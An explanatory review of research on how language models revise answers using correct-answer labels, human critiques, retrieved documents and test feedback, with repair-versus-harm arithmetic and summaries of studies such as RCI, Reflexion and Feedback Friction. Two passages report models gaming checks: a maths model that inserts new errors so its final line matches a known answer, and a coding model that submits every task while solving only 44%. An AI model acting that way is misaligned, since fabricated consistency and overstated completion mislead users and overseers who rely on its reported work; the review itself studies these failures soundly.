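# External feedback for language model revision: correct answers, human criticism and retrieved documents

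## What does it mean for a language model to revise an answer with external feedback?

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers a request by producing words one after another. Its first answer is a draft. The model can then use the draft and information about it to write a new answer, called a revision. External feedback, which some papers call extrinsic feedback, is information about a draft that comes from outside the model that wrote it, such as a stored correct answer, a remark by the person who asked, or a web page. Users often ask for revisions. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, asked for one.

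### One mistake, three sources of feedback

Suppose a user asks when Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* was first published, and the model answers 1831. The right year is 1818. A heavily revised edition came out in 1831, so the mistake is easy to make.

If the question comes from a test, the correct year is stored in a file. A program compares the draft with that year, finds a mismatch and sends the model the question, the draft and the word "wrong". Researchers call the stored answer, or a verdict derived from it, an oracle label. The verdict rules out 1831 but doesn't supply 1818, which the model still has to produce from what it learned in training. If the draft had been 1818, the program would have ended the loop and kept the answer.

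The user might instead reply that 1831 is the date of the revised edition and that the question was about the first. This reply is a critique, which is feedback that explains in words what is wrong with a draft and often how to fix it. A critique gives the model more information than a verdict of right or wrong because it identifies the source of the error, but it can also be mistaken.

In the third case, a search program looks up *Frankenstein* in an online encyclopedia and pastes a passage into the model's input. Finding documents and adding them to a model's input is called retrieval. The passage contains the missing fact, the publication date of 1 January 1818, but no judgement of the draft, so the model has to compare the two and resolve the conflict itself.

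Revision with external feedback follows the same steps each time. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares them to medicine, with the language model as the patient, a critic that makes the diagnosis and a refiner that applies the treatment. The model M turns a request x into a draft y = M(x), the critic C produces feedback f = C(x, y), and the refiner R produces the revision R(x, y, f). In the *Frankenstein* example, one model serves as both M and R, and only C changes. The feedback f can be a single number or a passage of text. A number is easy for a computer to process but carries little detail about what to change.

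Software tools can also provide feedback. For instance, a code interpreter runs a program the model has written and returns the error message or the failed test. Such checks matter because a finished answer can look the same whether or not it works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but had solved only 44% of its tasks, according to an outside check.

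### Revision without outside information

A model can also revise without external feedback. The user or an automatic script asks it to review its answer and fix any problems, and the model relies on its own judgement of the draft. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, and studied it partly because good external feedback is often unavailable in practice.

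In the example, intrinsic self-correction might work, since the year 1818 may well have appeared in the model's training data. The model might also leave 1831 in place, or replace a correct 1818 with 1831 because the request to review implied an error. If the model never learned the right date, rereading the draft will not supply it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about knowledge gaps in general, and adds that correction gets worse when the source of the critique has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the draft. Critiques from a second language model therefore call for care. They count as external, but two models trained on similar text can easily share an error.

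Lee and colleagues compared revision with and without external feedback. They gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems, in fields from mathematics to law, and graded each answer against a checklist of about ten points. When the models had to improve their answers unaided over five turns, the commercial reasoning models' scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 percentage points. When each model received the list of points it had missed, most of the larger ones passed 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose by 79.7 points to 98.4%. The gap is so wide partly because the feedback came from the grading checklist, and so largely told the models what the grader would look for. Still, the experiment shows that strong models could correct their answers once someone had told them what to fix, but were poor at finding the problems themselves.

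### Feedback while answering and feedback in training

In the process described so far, feedback enters the model's input while it answers. The feedback doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine what it writes, so the model may answer 1831 again when the next user asks about *Frankenstein*.

Feedback can instead change the parameters. Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with corrected answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from such scores, distinguishes between using them during training, while the model is producing an answer, and after it has answered. Corrections made through training can carry over to later questions. But Pan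 and colleagues note that outsiders cannot fine-tune many closed commercial models, and that the feedback has to exist at training time in a form a training procedure can use.

### Counting repairs and harms

A revision is a repair if it turns a wrong draft into a correct answer, and a harm if it turns a correct draft into a wrong one. The change in accuracy after revision reflects only the difference between the number of repairs and the number of harms.

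Let A be the share of drafts that are correct, r the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and h the share of correct drafts that it harms. Wrong drafts make up 1 − A of the total, so repairs add (1 − A)r to the accuracy. Correct drafts make up A, so harms take away Ah. This gives:

accuracy after revision = A + (1 − A)r − Ah

Revision pays when (1 − A)r is larger than Ah. Setting the two equal and dividing both sides by (1 − A)h gives the break-even condition:

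r/h = A/(1 − A)

At A = 0.5 the right-hand side is 1, so revision helps if it repairs wrong drafts at a higher rate than it harms correct ones. At A = 0.9 the right-hand side is 9, so the repair rate has to be nine times the harm rate just to keep accuracy the same. For example, a procedure might repair 30% of wrong drafts and harm 10% of correct ones. If 50 out of 100 drafts are correct, it repairs 15 and harms 5, and accuracy rises to 60%. If 90 are correct, it repairs 3 and harms 9, and accuracy falls to 84%, because there are fewer wrong drafts to repair and more correct ones to harm.

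*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) sets out this accounting, and *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) derives it independently. Reitich points out that the required ratio is 19 at A = 0.95. A procedure can repair at most all of the wrong drafts, so at this value of A any harm rate above 1/19, or about 5%, guarantees a loss.

Real counts show the same effect. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked intrinsic self-correction in 29 open models. Two of the results happen to have the same repair rate:

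| Model and task | Drafts correct | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts harmed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The larger model was far more careful with its correct drafts and still lost accuracy, because it had so many of them.

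Both r and h depend on the task, the instruction and the rest of the input, so they aren't fixed traits of a model. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again with another model's worked solutions in view. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it saw solutions from Llama 3.2. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it saw solutions from Mistral, the weaker model, because Llama repaired 32 wrong answers but made 114 correct ones wrong.

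Good outside information should raise r, the share of wrong answers repaired, lower h, the share of correct answers harmed, or both. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) measured these rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard question sets. A method in which the model checks its own draft repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and harmed 7.5% of correct ones, while a method that looks up evidence repaired 47.1% and harmed 4.5%. Revision breaks even when A, the share of drafts that are correct, equals r/(r + h). At those rates, the first method would stop improving overall accuracy once about 84% of drafts were correct, and the second at about 91%.

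The effect on harm can be much larger. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a model corrected speech transcripts. From the text alone, it introduced errors into 12.8% to 31.9% of the transcripts that had none, depending on the collection. When it also had the recording, it did so in 1.0% to 2.6%. The exact figures are uncertain because some collections contained few error-free transcripts. With the recording, the model changed fewer words, so it also repaired slightly less.

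If revision is repeated and both rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards the same quantity, r/(r + h), and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − r − h. In the worked example, the limit is 75%. Accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 60% and then 66%, while accuracy that starts at 90% falls to 84% and then 80.4%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula of this form and reports that measured accuracy follows it closely across several models and datasets.

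One solution is to revise only the drafts that need it. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, restate the rule for partly correct answers. A draft is worth revising only if the share of required facts it lacks is at least h/(r + h), where r is now the share of missing facts that revision recovers and h is the share of correct facts it damages. In their tests on financial questions, a general instruction to check the draft against the evidence recovered 8.1% of missing facts and damaged 6.7% of correct ones. At those rates, a draft would have to lack about 45% of the required facts for the check to be worthwhile.

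Measured rates can also mislead because most experiments use a program to extract the final answer from the model's text, and the program scores a correct answer in an unexpected format as wrong. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reran the same models and tasks with two sets of prompts that differed in how often the program failed to extract an answer, and revision appeared harmful with one set and helpful with the other.

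### Which question does an experiment answer?

Claims that models can or cannot correct themselves often rest on experiments that differ in what the model had to work with. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, sorted the literature by three research questions:

1. Can a model correct its best possible draft unaided?
2. Can it correct its best possible draft with the help of outside information?
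3. Is the final answer better than what other methods produce?

The best possible draft is one that the model wrote with every resource the revision step can use. If the draft is poorer than that, an experimenter can make revision look more effective than it is. For example, an earlier study reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task that requires writing a text containing certain words. When Huang and colleagues gave the model clearer instructions for the draft, it scored 81.8 before any revision, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

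Kamoi and colleagues then classify the set-ups. An unrealistic set-up uses information that nobody would have in a real application, typically the correct answer. A realistic one is fair if it starts from the best possible draft and unfair if it does not. Applied to the sources of feedback above, the scheme looks like this:

| Set-up | Category | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model rereads its own draft | Realistic, fair | 1 |
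| A code interpreter runs the draft program | Realistic, fair | 2 |
| The model searches both before and after drafting | Realistic, fair | 2 |
| The model searches only after drafting | Realistic, unfair | 3 |
| A program compares the draft with the stored answer | Unrealistic | None |

An interpreter needs a program to run, so it is of little use before the model has written a draft. A search engine could have found the *Frankenstein* page from the start, so a model that drafts without it begins at a disadvantage that the later search removes. This makes the comparison unfair, but it doesn't affect whether the method is useful.

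Human comments are harder to classify. Kamoi and colleagues group them with correct answers as oracle information, which makes sense for a system that has to run unattended. In a conversation, though, the user is already there, and a comment may be the easiest feedback to get.

Their answer to the first question, based on evidence up to May 2024, was no for general tasks, with exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. Newer models benefit from unaided revision on more tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on every benchmark tested when results are pooled across models. The gains were largest on logic puzzles with easily verified solutions, where a second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average. In Zhang's results, however, unaided revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

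Kamoi and colleagues answered yes to the second question, provided the outside feedback is reliable. They left the third open because few studies had compared revision with a strong alternative that uses a similar amount of computation. One such alternative is to sample several answers and take the most common one. When Huang and colleagues had copies of a model debate school mathematics problems, accuracy was 83.0% with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine answers. For retrieved documents, the obvious alternative is standard retrieval-augmented generation (standard RAG), in which the model reads the documents before it drafts an answer.

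## What does knowing the correct answer add to a revision loop?

A program that has the correct answer can use it to tell the model that its draft is wrong and to decide when to stop revising. Two well-known methods from 2023 relied on the answer to decide when to stop, which protects correct drafts no matter how badly the model revises.

### Stopping at the right answer

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) introduced Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI) in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*. Most of the paper is about operating a computer, but they also tested the method on eight sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions. After drafting an answer, the model receives one instruction to review it for problems and a second to improve it based on those problems. On the question sets, a program compared each answer with the stored correct answer and ended the loop when they matched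 or after two rounds. Neither instruction includes the result of that comparison, so a model that had dated *Frankenstein* to 1831 would see only a request to look for problems.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested a loop in which the model learned whether its answer was correct. The test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A program accepted an answer only if it matched the stored one exactly. After a failure, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, then tried again with up to three of these reflections in its input. The loop ended at a match or after three failures in a row. GPT-4's score rose from 68% to 80% when the input contained the relevant passages, and from 39% to 51% when the model had to find them in Wikipedia.

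Both methods stop the loop when a draft is correct, so the model never revises a correct answer. The harm rate h is therefore zero, and the accuracy formula becomes A + (1 − A)r, which is never lower than A. Accuracy rises if the reviser repairs even one wrong draft. Later rounds also can't lower accuracy, because the program keeps a repaired answer as soon as it appears.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise its answers with and without correct-answer labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 78.0% before revision, 85.4% after revision with labels and 72.8% after revision without them. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the three scores were 64.6%, 68.1% and 46.1%. They attributed the drops without labels to the model finding fault with correct answers. These results are in an appendix, and the main tables show only the scores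 with labels.

### The same loop with and without labels

Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper centres on comparing revision with and without the correct answer. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for at most two rounds. In one condition, the program stopped the loop once the answer was correct. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, while GPT-4 answered a random 200 from each to save money. Both models also answered the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion experiment, but without any documents.

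| Model and test | Draft | After revision with labels | After two rounds without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The HotpotQA results cover only 100 questions, so each question is worth one percentage point. GPT-3.5's gain there is three questions and its loss is one. Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of their analysis of changed answers because the sample was so small.

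The labels helped mostly by preventing the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, revision with labels produced four more correct answers out of 200, while revision without them produced 13 fewer. The loss was larger for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where revision without labels lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 41.8%. Even if GPT-3.5 repaired none of its wrong drafts, it must have spoiled at least 45% of its correct ones. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options in this test often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them.

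Changing the wording of the request did not help in tests on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. None of the three versions tried, including one that told the model to assume its answer could be either correct or incorrect, raised accuracy above that of the draft. The smallest loss was half a percentage point, and Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to as low as 30.5% on GSM8K.

### How far would guessing get?

A label also inflates the gains on multiple-choice tests, because each rejected answer leaves fewer options to choose from. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. Suppose that GPT-3.5 writes its drafts as before, but that a random guesser replaces it for the revisions. The calculation needs four assumptions:

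- Each question has exactly one correct option.
- Every wrong draft names one of the other four.
- The guesser picks evenly among the options not yet tried.
- The program stops at the correct one.

The drafts are right 75.8% of the time and wrong 24.2%. The first retry has a one in four chance of success, so it raises accuracy by 6.05 percentage points. The second retry repairs a third of the remaining 18.15 points, which adds another 6.05 and brings accuracy to 75.8 + 6.05 + 6.05 = 87.9%. In general, n retries on a test with m options repair n/(m − 1) of the wrong drafts, so with five options, two retries repair half of them and four retries repair them all.

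The first version of the paper by Huang and colleagues includes this comparison, with the same 87.9%, but the later version drops it from the discussion of these results. (The formula printed in the first version would divide by five at the first retry, but its table fits division by four and then three.) Guessing alone would account for 12.1 of the 13.9 points gained, which makes the reported 89.7% much less impressive. The remaining 1.8 points are about 22 of the 1,221 questions, somewhat more than chance variation in the guesser's score would usually produce. GPT-3.5 may well have reached many of its corrections by reasoning, but the score can't show whether it did.

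The same calculation works for other multiple-choice results. AQuA is a set of algebra problems with five options each, and StrategyQA contains yes/no questions, so reversing a rejected StrategyQA answer always gives the correct one.

| Test and model | Draft | Guessing, up to two retries | Revision with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 | 82.0% | 91.0% | 85.5% |
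| CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 in the RCI paper | 64.6% | 82.3% | 68.1% |
| AQuA, GPT-3.5 in the RCI paper | 60.2% | 80.1% | 67.3% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 in the RCI paper | 48.8% | 100% | 61.8% |

In four of the five rows, the model did worse than a guesser. The comparison is partly unfair because the guesser rules out each rejected answer, while the RCI instructions never say that the answer was wrong, and GPT-4 in particular tended to keep its answers. Even so, a loop that checks against the correct answers and scores only 61.8% on yes/no questions is making poor use of them.

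Guessing hardly helps on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. Trying again could still produce a gain there, because a model that samples its words at random may solve a problem on the second attempt that it missed on the first. Shinn and colleagues checked for this on HotpotQA and found that repeated attempts without reflections solved none of the questions the model had failed the first time. In a further comparison, showing the model its last attempt helped, and adding a written reflection helped by another 8 points. These figures are rough, with only 100 questions, but they suggest that the reflections helped beyond the effect of extra attempts.

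### Why test with an answer that users won't have?

Huang and colleagues object that anyone who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask a model for it. Kamoi and colleagues likewise class RCI's question-answering runs and Reflexion's HotpotQA runs as unrealistic. The objection is hard to dispute if the setup is meant to describe a product, since a user who asks when *Frankenstein* was published can't supply a program that checks whether the answer is 1818.

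The results still set an upper limit for this procedure, because no rule for choosing among the answers a model has already produced can beat one that picks a correct answer whenever there is one. With these instructions and two rounds of revision, GPT-3.5 could have reached at most 84.3% on GSM8K, however well it judged its own work. It reached 74.7% without labels, so perfect judgement would have added 9.6 points. More rounds, or telling the model whether its answer was correct, might raise the limit.

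In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues allow another exception for someone who knows the answer and wants the reasoning that leads to it. For training, worked solutions can be more valuable than the answers themselves.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Correct information can also separate two abilities that revision normally combines, finding errors and correcting them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five artificial tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special training marked the first mistaken step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth.

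Models did much worse at finding the mistakes. They had to name the exact step or state that there was no mistake. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9% overall, when it judged the steps one at a time.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. They kept everything before the mistaken step, asked the model to redo that step up to eight times until it produced a different one, and let it continue from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a random location.

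| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Correct answers harmed, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Correct answers harmed, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
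| Closing brackets in order | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

Revising from the true error location repaired between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as revising from a random one, which supports the claim that finding the error is a large part of the difficulty. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location, so "can correct them" in the title overstates the result. The harm figures are also unreliable, because four of the tasks had only 45 solutions with a correct answer.

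Revision can spoil correct answers here because the label marks a faulty step, whereas RCI's label marks a wrong answer. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, and reworking that step can then change it. On the shuffled objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that an initial accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, but an initial accuracy of 99% would fall to 92.8%. In their simulations of error finders of varying quality, gains exceeded losses on most tasks once the finder was right about 60–70% of the time. GPT-4 did not reach that level overall.

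In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested whether a correct reference solution helps models find the mistake in a faulty step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem. On school-level problems, GPT-4o located the first wrong step 54.5% of the time without the reference and 63.6% with it. On a harder set, its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 43.7%. One obstacle is that the reference may use a different method, so its steps don't line up with the faulty ones. When the models first rewrote the reference in the style of the faulty solution, most of them did better, and Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 61.3% on the easier set.

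Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in such problems, got worse with the reference, falling from 45.0% to 30.4% on the easier set. When asked to rewrite the solution correctly, it often left the original mistake in place and added new errors later so that the last line matched the known answer. It could solve at least one of these problems on its own. The experiment included no models trained for long reasoning, which may do better.

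### Tasks with a checker

For some tasks, a program can check an answer without having the correct one stored. Kim and colleagues used such a check on computer-control tasks. If the model wrote a command in a form that the computer could not execute, the loop ran again, up to three times. The check could not catch a well-formed command to click the wrong button.

Programming tests go further because they check what the code does. Shinn and colleagues had the model write up to six tests for its own program and revise the program when one failed. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. The quality of the tests explains much of the difference. Of the programs that passed the model's tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, and the loop submitted these without revising them. On MBPP, 59% of the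 programs that failed the tests were correct, and revising them risked introducing errors.

A smaller experiment separated the effect of tests from that of written reflections. On 50 hard exercises in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt. With reflections but no tests it solved 52%, because it kept editing programs that already worked. With tests but no reflections it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four exercises, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. The tests kept GPT-4 from breaking correct programs, and the reflections helped it repair incorrect ones.

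### Newer reasoning models without labels

The models in these experiments were not reasoning models, which work through a problem at length, often checking their own steps, before answering. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), the CorrectBench paper, tested revision methods on two models it classes as reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed under RCI and under Self-Refine, in which the model also criticises and rewrites its own work. MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

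| Test | DeepSeek-V3, RCI | DeepSeek-V3, Self-Refine | QwQ-32B, RCI | QwQ-32B, Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA | −9.6 | −0.6 | −14.9 | +0.1 |
| GSM8K | +0.2 | +4.0 | −6.4 | +20.4 |
| AQuA | −4.9 | +11.2 | +7.5 | +17.2 |
| MATH | +1.1 | −0.2 | −11.8 | +7.6 |
| GPQA | −4.1 | +19.8 | +2.6 | +15.5 |

RCI did little for DeepSeek-V3 and again lowered scores most on CommonSenseQA, though neither model's score fell by nearly as much as the 34 points GPT-3.5 lost there in 2023. The large gains under Self-Refine call for caution because some starting scores were very low. QwQ-32B started at only 63.4% on GSM8K, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B started at 90.2%. On GPQA, which has four options per question, most of the models tested started below the 25% expected from guessing. These scores suggest that some first answers were marked wrong for their format, which a second pass can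 fix without improving the reasoning. Each test also had only about 100 questions. The table omits the benchmark's Reflexion runs because labels may have guided them. The benchmark's printed example of Reflexion ends with a message that the answer is correct.

The paper concludes that added revision takes reasoning models longer and helps them little, since they already check their work before answering. Its evidence is thin because it gives only starting scores for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two better-known reasoning models. But the conclusion agrees with the small changes that Lee and colleagues found in commercial reasoning models. The 2026 tests by Stav and colleagues and by Zhang, on wider groups of models, had conflicting results.

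High starting scores also limit how much knowing the correct answer can add. DeepSeek-V3 began at 95.1% on GSM8K, so a loop that stopped once the answer was correct could gain at most 4.9 points.

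## Do models accept accurate feedback from a source that knows the answer?

A source that knows the answer can point to the faulty step in a draft instead of only marking the draft wrong, so a model that fully uses this feedback should be able to fix most of its wrong drafts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction* on five models from late 2024 and early 2025. All five stopped improving before they reached the accuracy that the feedback should have made possible.

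### The experiment

One model, the solver, answers a question, and a program compares its answer with the stored correct answer. If they differ, a second model writes feedback. This model sees the question, the solver's earlier attempts, the correct answer and, if the test supplies one, a worked solution. It is instructed to identify the wrong steps, or explain how to reach the answer, without revealing the answer. The solver then receives the question again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on each. The process stops when the solver answers correctly or after ten rounds.

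In the paper's example, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then 2 more. The solver correctly calculates that 35 remain after the first loss, but then subtracts 2 from 58 and answers 56. After receiving a critique with the instruction to subtract 2 from 35 instead, the solver correctly answers 33.

The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, its reasoning mode. They worked on nine tasks:

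- AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a difficult US school mathematics competition, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems
- GPQA, the graduate-level science test
- MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro, which are multiple-choice tests in many subjects
- TriviaQA and PopQA, which ask for facts
- multiplication of five-digit numbers, in an ordinary and an altered version

The feedback model sometimes revealed the answer despite its instructions, so a program masked the answer before the solver saw the critique. In multiple-choice tests, the program hid the letter of the correct option, and in TriviaQA it hid every accepted form of the answer. For multiplication, it also hid the partial products, because the solver could have added them to get the answer. The critique could still include other steps of the solution.

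### Bare verdicts and explanations

Jiang and colleagues compared three grades of feedback. At the lowest, the solver was told only that its answer was incorrect and asked to try again. At the middle grade, the solver could see the correct answer while it criticised its own attempt, but not when it tried again. At the highest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critique from the same information. In preliminary tests, GPT-4.1 mini's feedback was about as good as Claude 3.7's and cheaper.

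This comparison covers only the Llama models, to save money. The table shows how much higher each solver's final score was with GPT-4.1 mini's critiques than with verdicts alone.

| Solver | AIME 2024, 30 problems | GPQA, 198 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 points (8 problems) | +6.6 points (13 problems) |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 points (10 problems) | +13.1 points (26 problems) |
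| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 points (8 problems) | +10.6 points (21 problems) |

Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with the critiques. Both versions of the loop allowed the same number of attempts, so these differences come from the explanations.

The models also used the verdicts poorly on GPQA. Each question has four options, so a solver that ruled out each rejected one would need at most three retries. After ten rounds of bare verdicts, Maverick had reached only about 86%. Apart from any answers that the scoring program couldn't read, it must have kept returning to options already marked wrong. Across the multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues found that solvers often stayed with one or two options throughout.

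Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even with the best critiques, the strongest solvers finished 15 to 25% below their target accuracy on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. Both versions of Claude scored nearly perfectly on ordinary multiplication. When the solver had to read the numbers in base 16, where "10" means sixteen, no model scored above 20%. That result may reflect weak base-16 arithmetic as much as poor use of feedback.

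### How the target accuracy works

Jiang and colleagues define target accuracy as the accuracy of an ideal model that successfully uses all the feedback. They give no formula for it, but refer to how they categorized the problems that remained unsolved. They attribute a failure to feedback resistance if the critique was clear and accurate but the solver didn't act on it properly. The other two categories are poor feedback and miscellaneous causes, such as an ambiguous question or a correct answer in the wrong format.

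The most natural reading is that an ideal model would solve the problems in the first category and still fail the rest. Let U be the share of all problems that are unsolved after the last round, and f the share of those failures that count as resistance. Then:

target accuracy = (1 − U) + Uf

Uf is the gap between the target accuracy and the actual accuracy. For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking on GPQA, 85.7% of the failures counted as resistance and 14.3% as poor feedback. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are six problems for resistance and one for poor feedback. If the model failed seven of 198 problems, its final accuracy would be 96.5%, the target would be 99.5% and the gap would be 3 points, which matches the lower end of the reported range.

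This target assumes that good feedback is enough to solve any problem. A solver that understands a critique and tries to follow it may still lack the skill to carry out the next step, which widens the gap just as ignoring the critique would.

### How many failures were resistance?

The next table shows the share of unsolved problems that the study put down to resistance.

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
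|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

The 100% entries are based on few problems. If every failure is resistance, the target is 100% and the gap equals the share of unsolved problems. A gap of 15 to 25% on AIME therefore means five to seven problems for each model. The same calculation for Claude 3.7 on GPQA gives roughly 6 to 15 problems. If poor feedback caused a third of all failures, a sample of six would still contain no such case about 9% of the time, since (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09. The MMLU Pro figures are more informative because the percentages for extended thinking imply at least 78 failures. More than a third of those failures had a cause other than resistance, usually poor feedback.

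OpenAI's o4-mini model did the sorting, using the first five rounds of each failed attempt and the reference solution. Two people independently labelled 50 randomly chosen errors from each task, and their labels agreed with o4-mini's in 96% of cases. This suggests that o4-mini applied the categories much as people would, but the categories are broad. Its instructions described resistance as a failure to "incorporate feedback properly", which covers both ignoring a critique and trying unsuccessfully to follow it. The instructions included a separate label for problems beyond the tested model's knowledge, but o4-mini can only guess where that limit lies.

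One of the paper's examples of resistance is debatable. The question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, another name for the Green Revolution, and the options were rice, wheat, barley and millet. Scout chose wheat and cited the work of the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The critique called this answer mistaken and suggested looking for the cereal that breeders had first targeted, but gave no other reason to reject wheat. Scout chose wheat again. It could have tried one of the other three, but wheat is a defensible answer, since Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico came before the high-yielding rice of the 1960s.

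In a more convincing example, Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. It answered 1/4 instead of 1/2 because it assumed that the region was a smaller rectangle. The critique pointed out that slanted lines bound the region. Scout wrote that this had changed its understanding, described the slanted lines correctly, and answered 1/4 again. More than 95% of the time, solvers replied that they understood the feedback, so such a reply is little guide to whether the next answer will improve.

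### Attempted remedies

Jiang and colleagues first tried raising the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. They started at 0 and added 0.15 each round, hoping that more varied answers would include the right one. The answers became more varied, but accuracy hardly improved.

The next experiment added a filter. In each round the solver produced 25 answers, a program removed those that matched an earlier wrong answer, and the solver submitted a random one of the rest. If nothing remained, it submitted a random one of the 25. Scores rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below target. On multiple-choice questions the filter works partly by elimination, so the gain doesn't show that the model made better use of the critiques. GPQA scores also stayed below 100%. Leaving aside unreadable answers, this means that on some questions all 25 samples must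 have repeated options the program had already rejected.

The solver also did about equally well whether it received the history as a conversation or everything in one block of text.

### Looking for a cause

The clearest pattern involved confidence. To measure it, Jiang and colleagues had the solver answer the same question 50 times and grouped the samples by final answer. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, the semantic entropy is:

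H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when all fifty answers are identical and 0.69 when they split evenly between two answers, so low entropy means high confidence. Feedback corrected close to none of the wrong answers at the lowest entropies and between 40% and 80% of them at the highest. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence predicts its resistance to feedback.

This result is partly circular, because the solver's input for the 50 samples already contained its previous answer and the critique. If the solver then repeats its old answer 50 times, the low entropy is itself a sign of resistance. An appendix reports confidence before any feedback, measured by the probability the model assigned to the words of its first answer. This measure predicted whether the first answer was correct, but did not consistently predict whether feedback would improve it.

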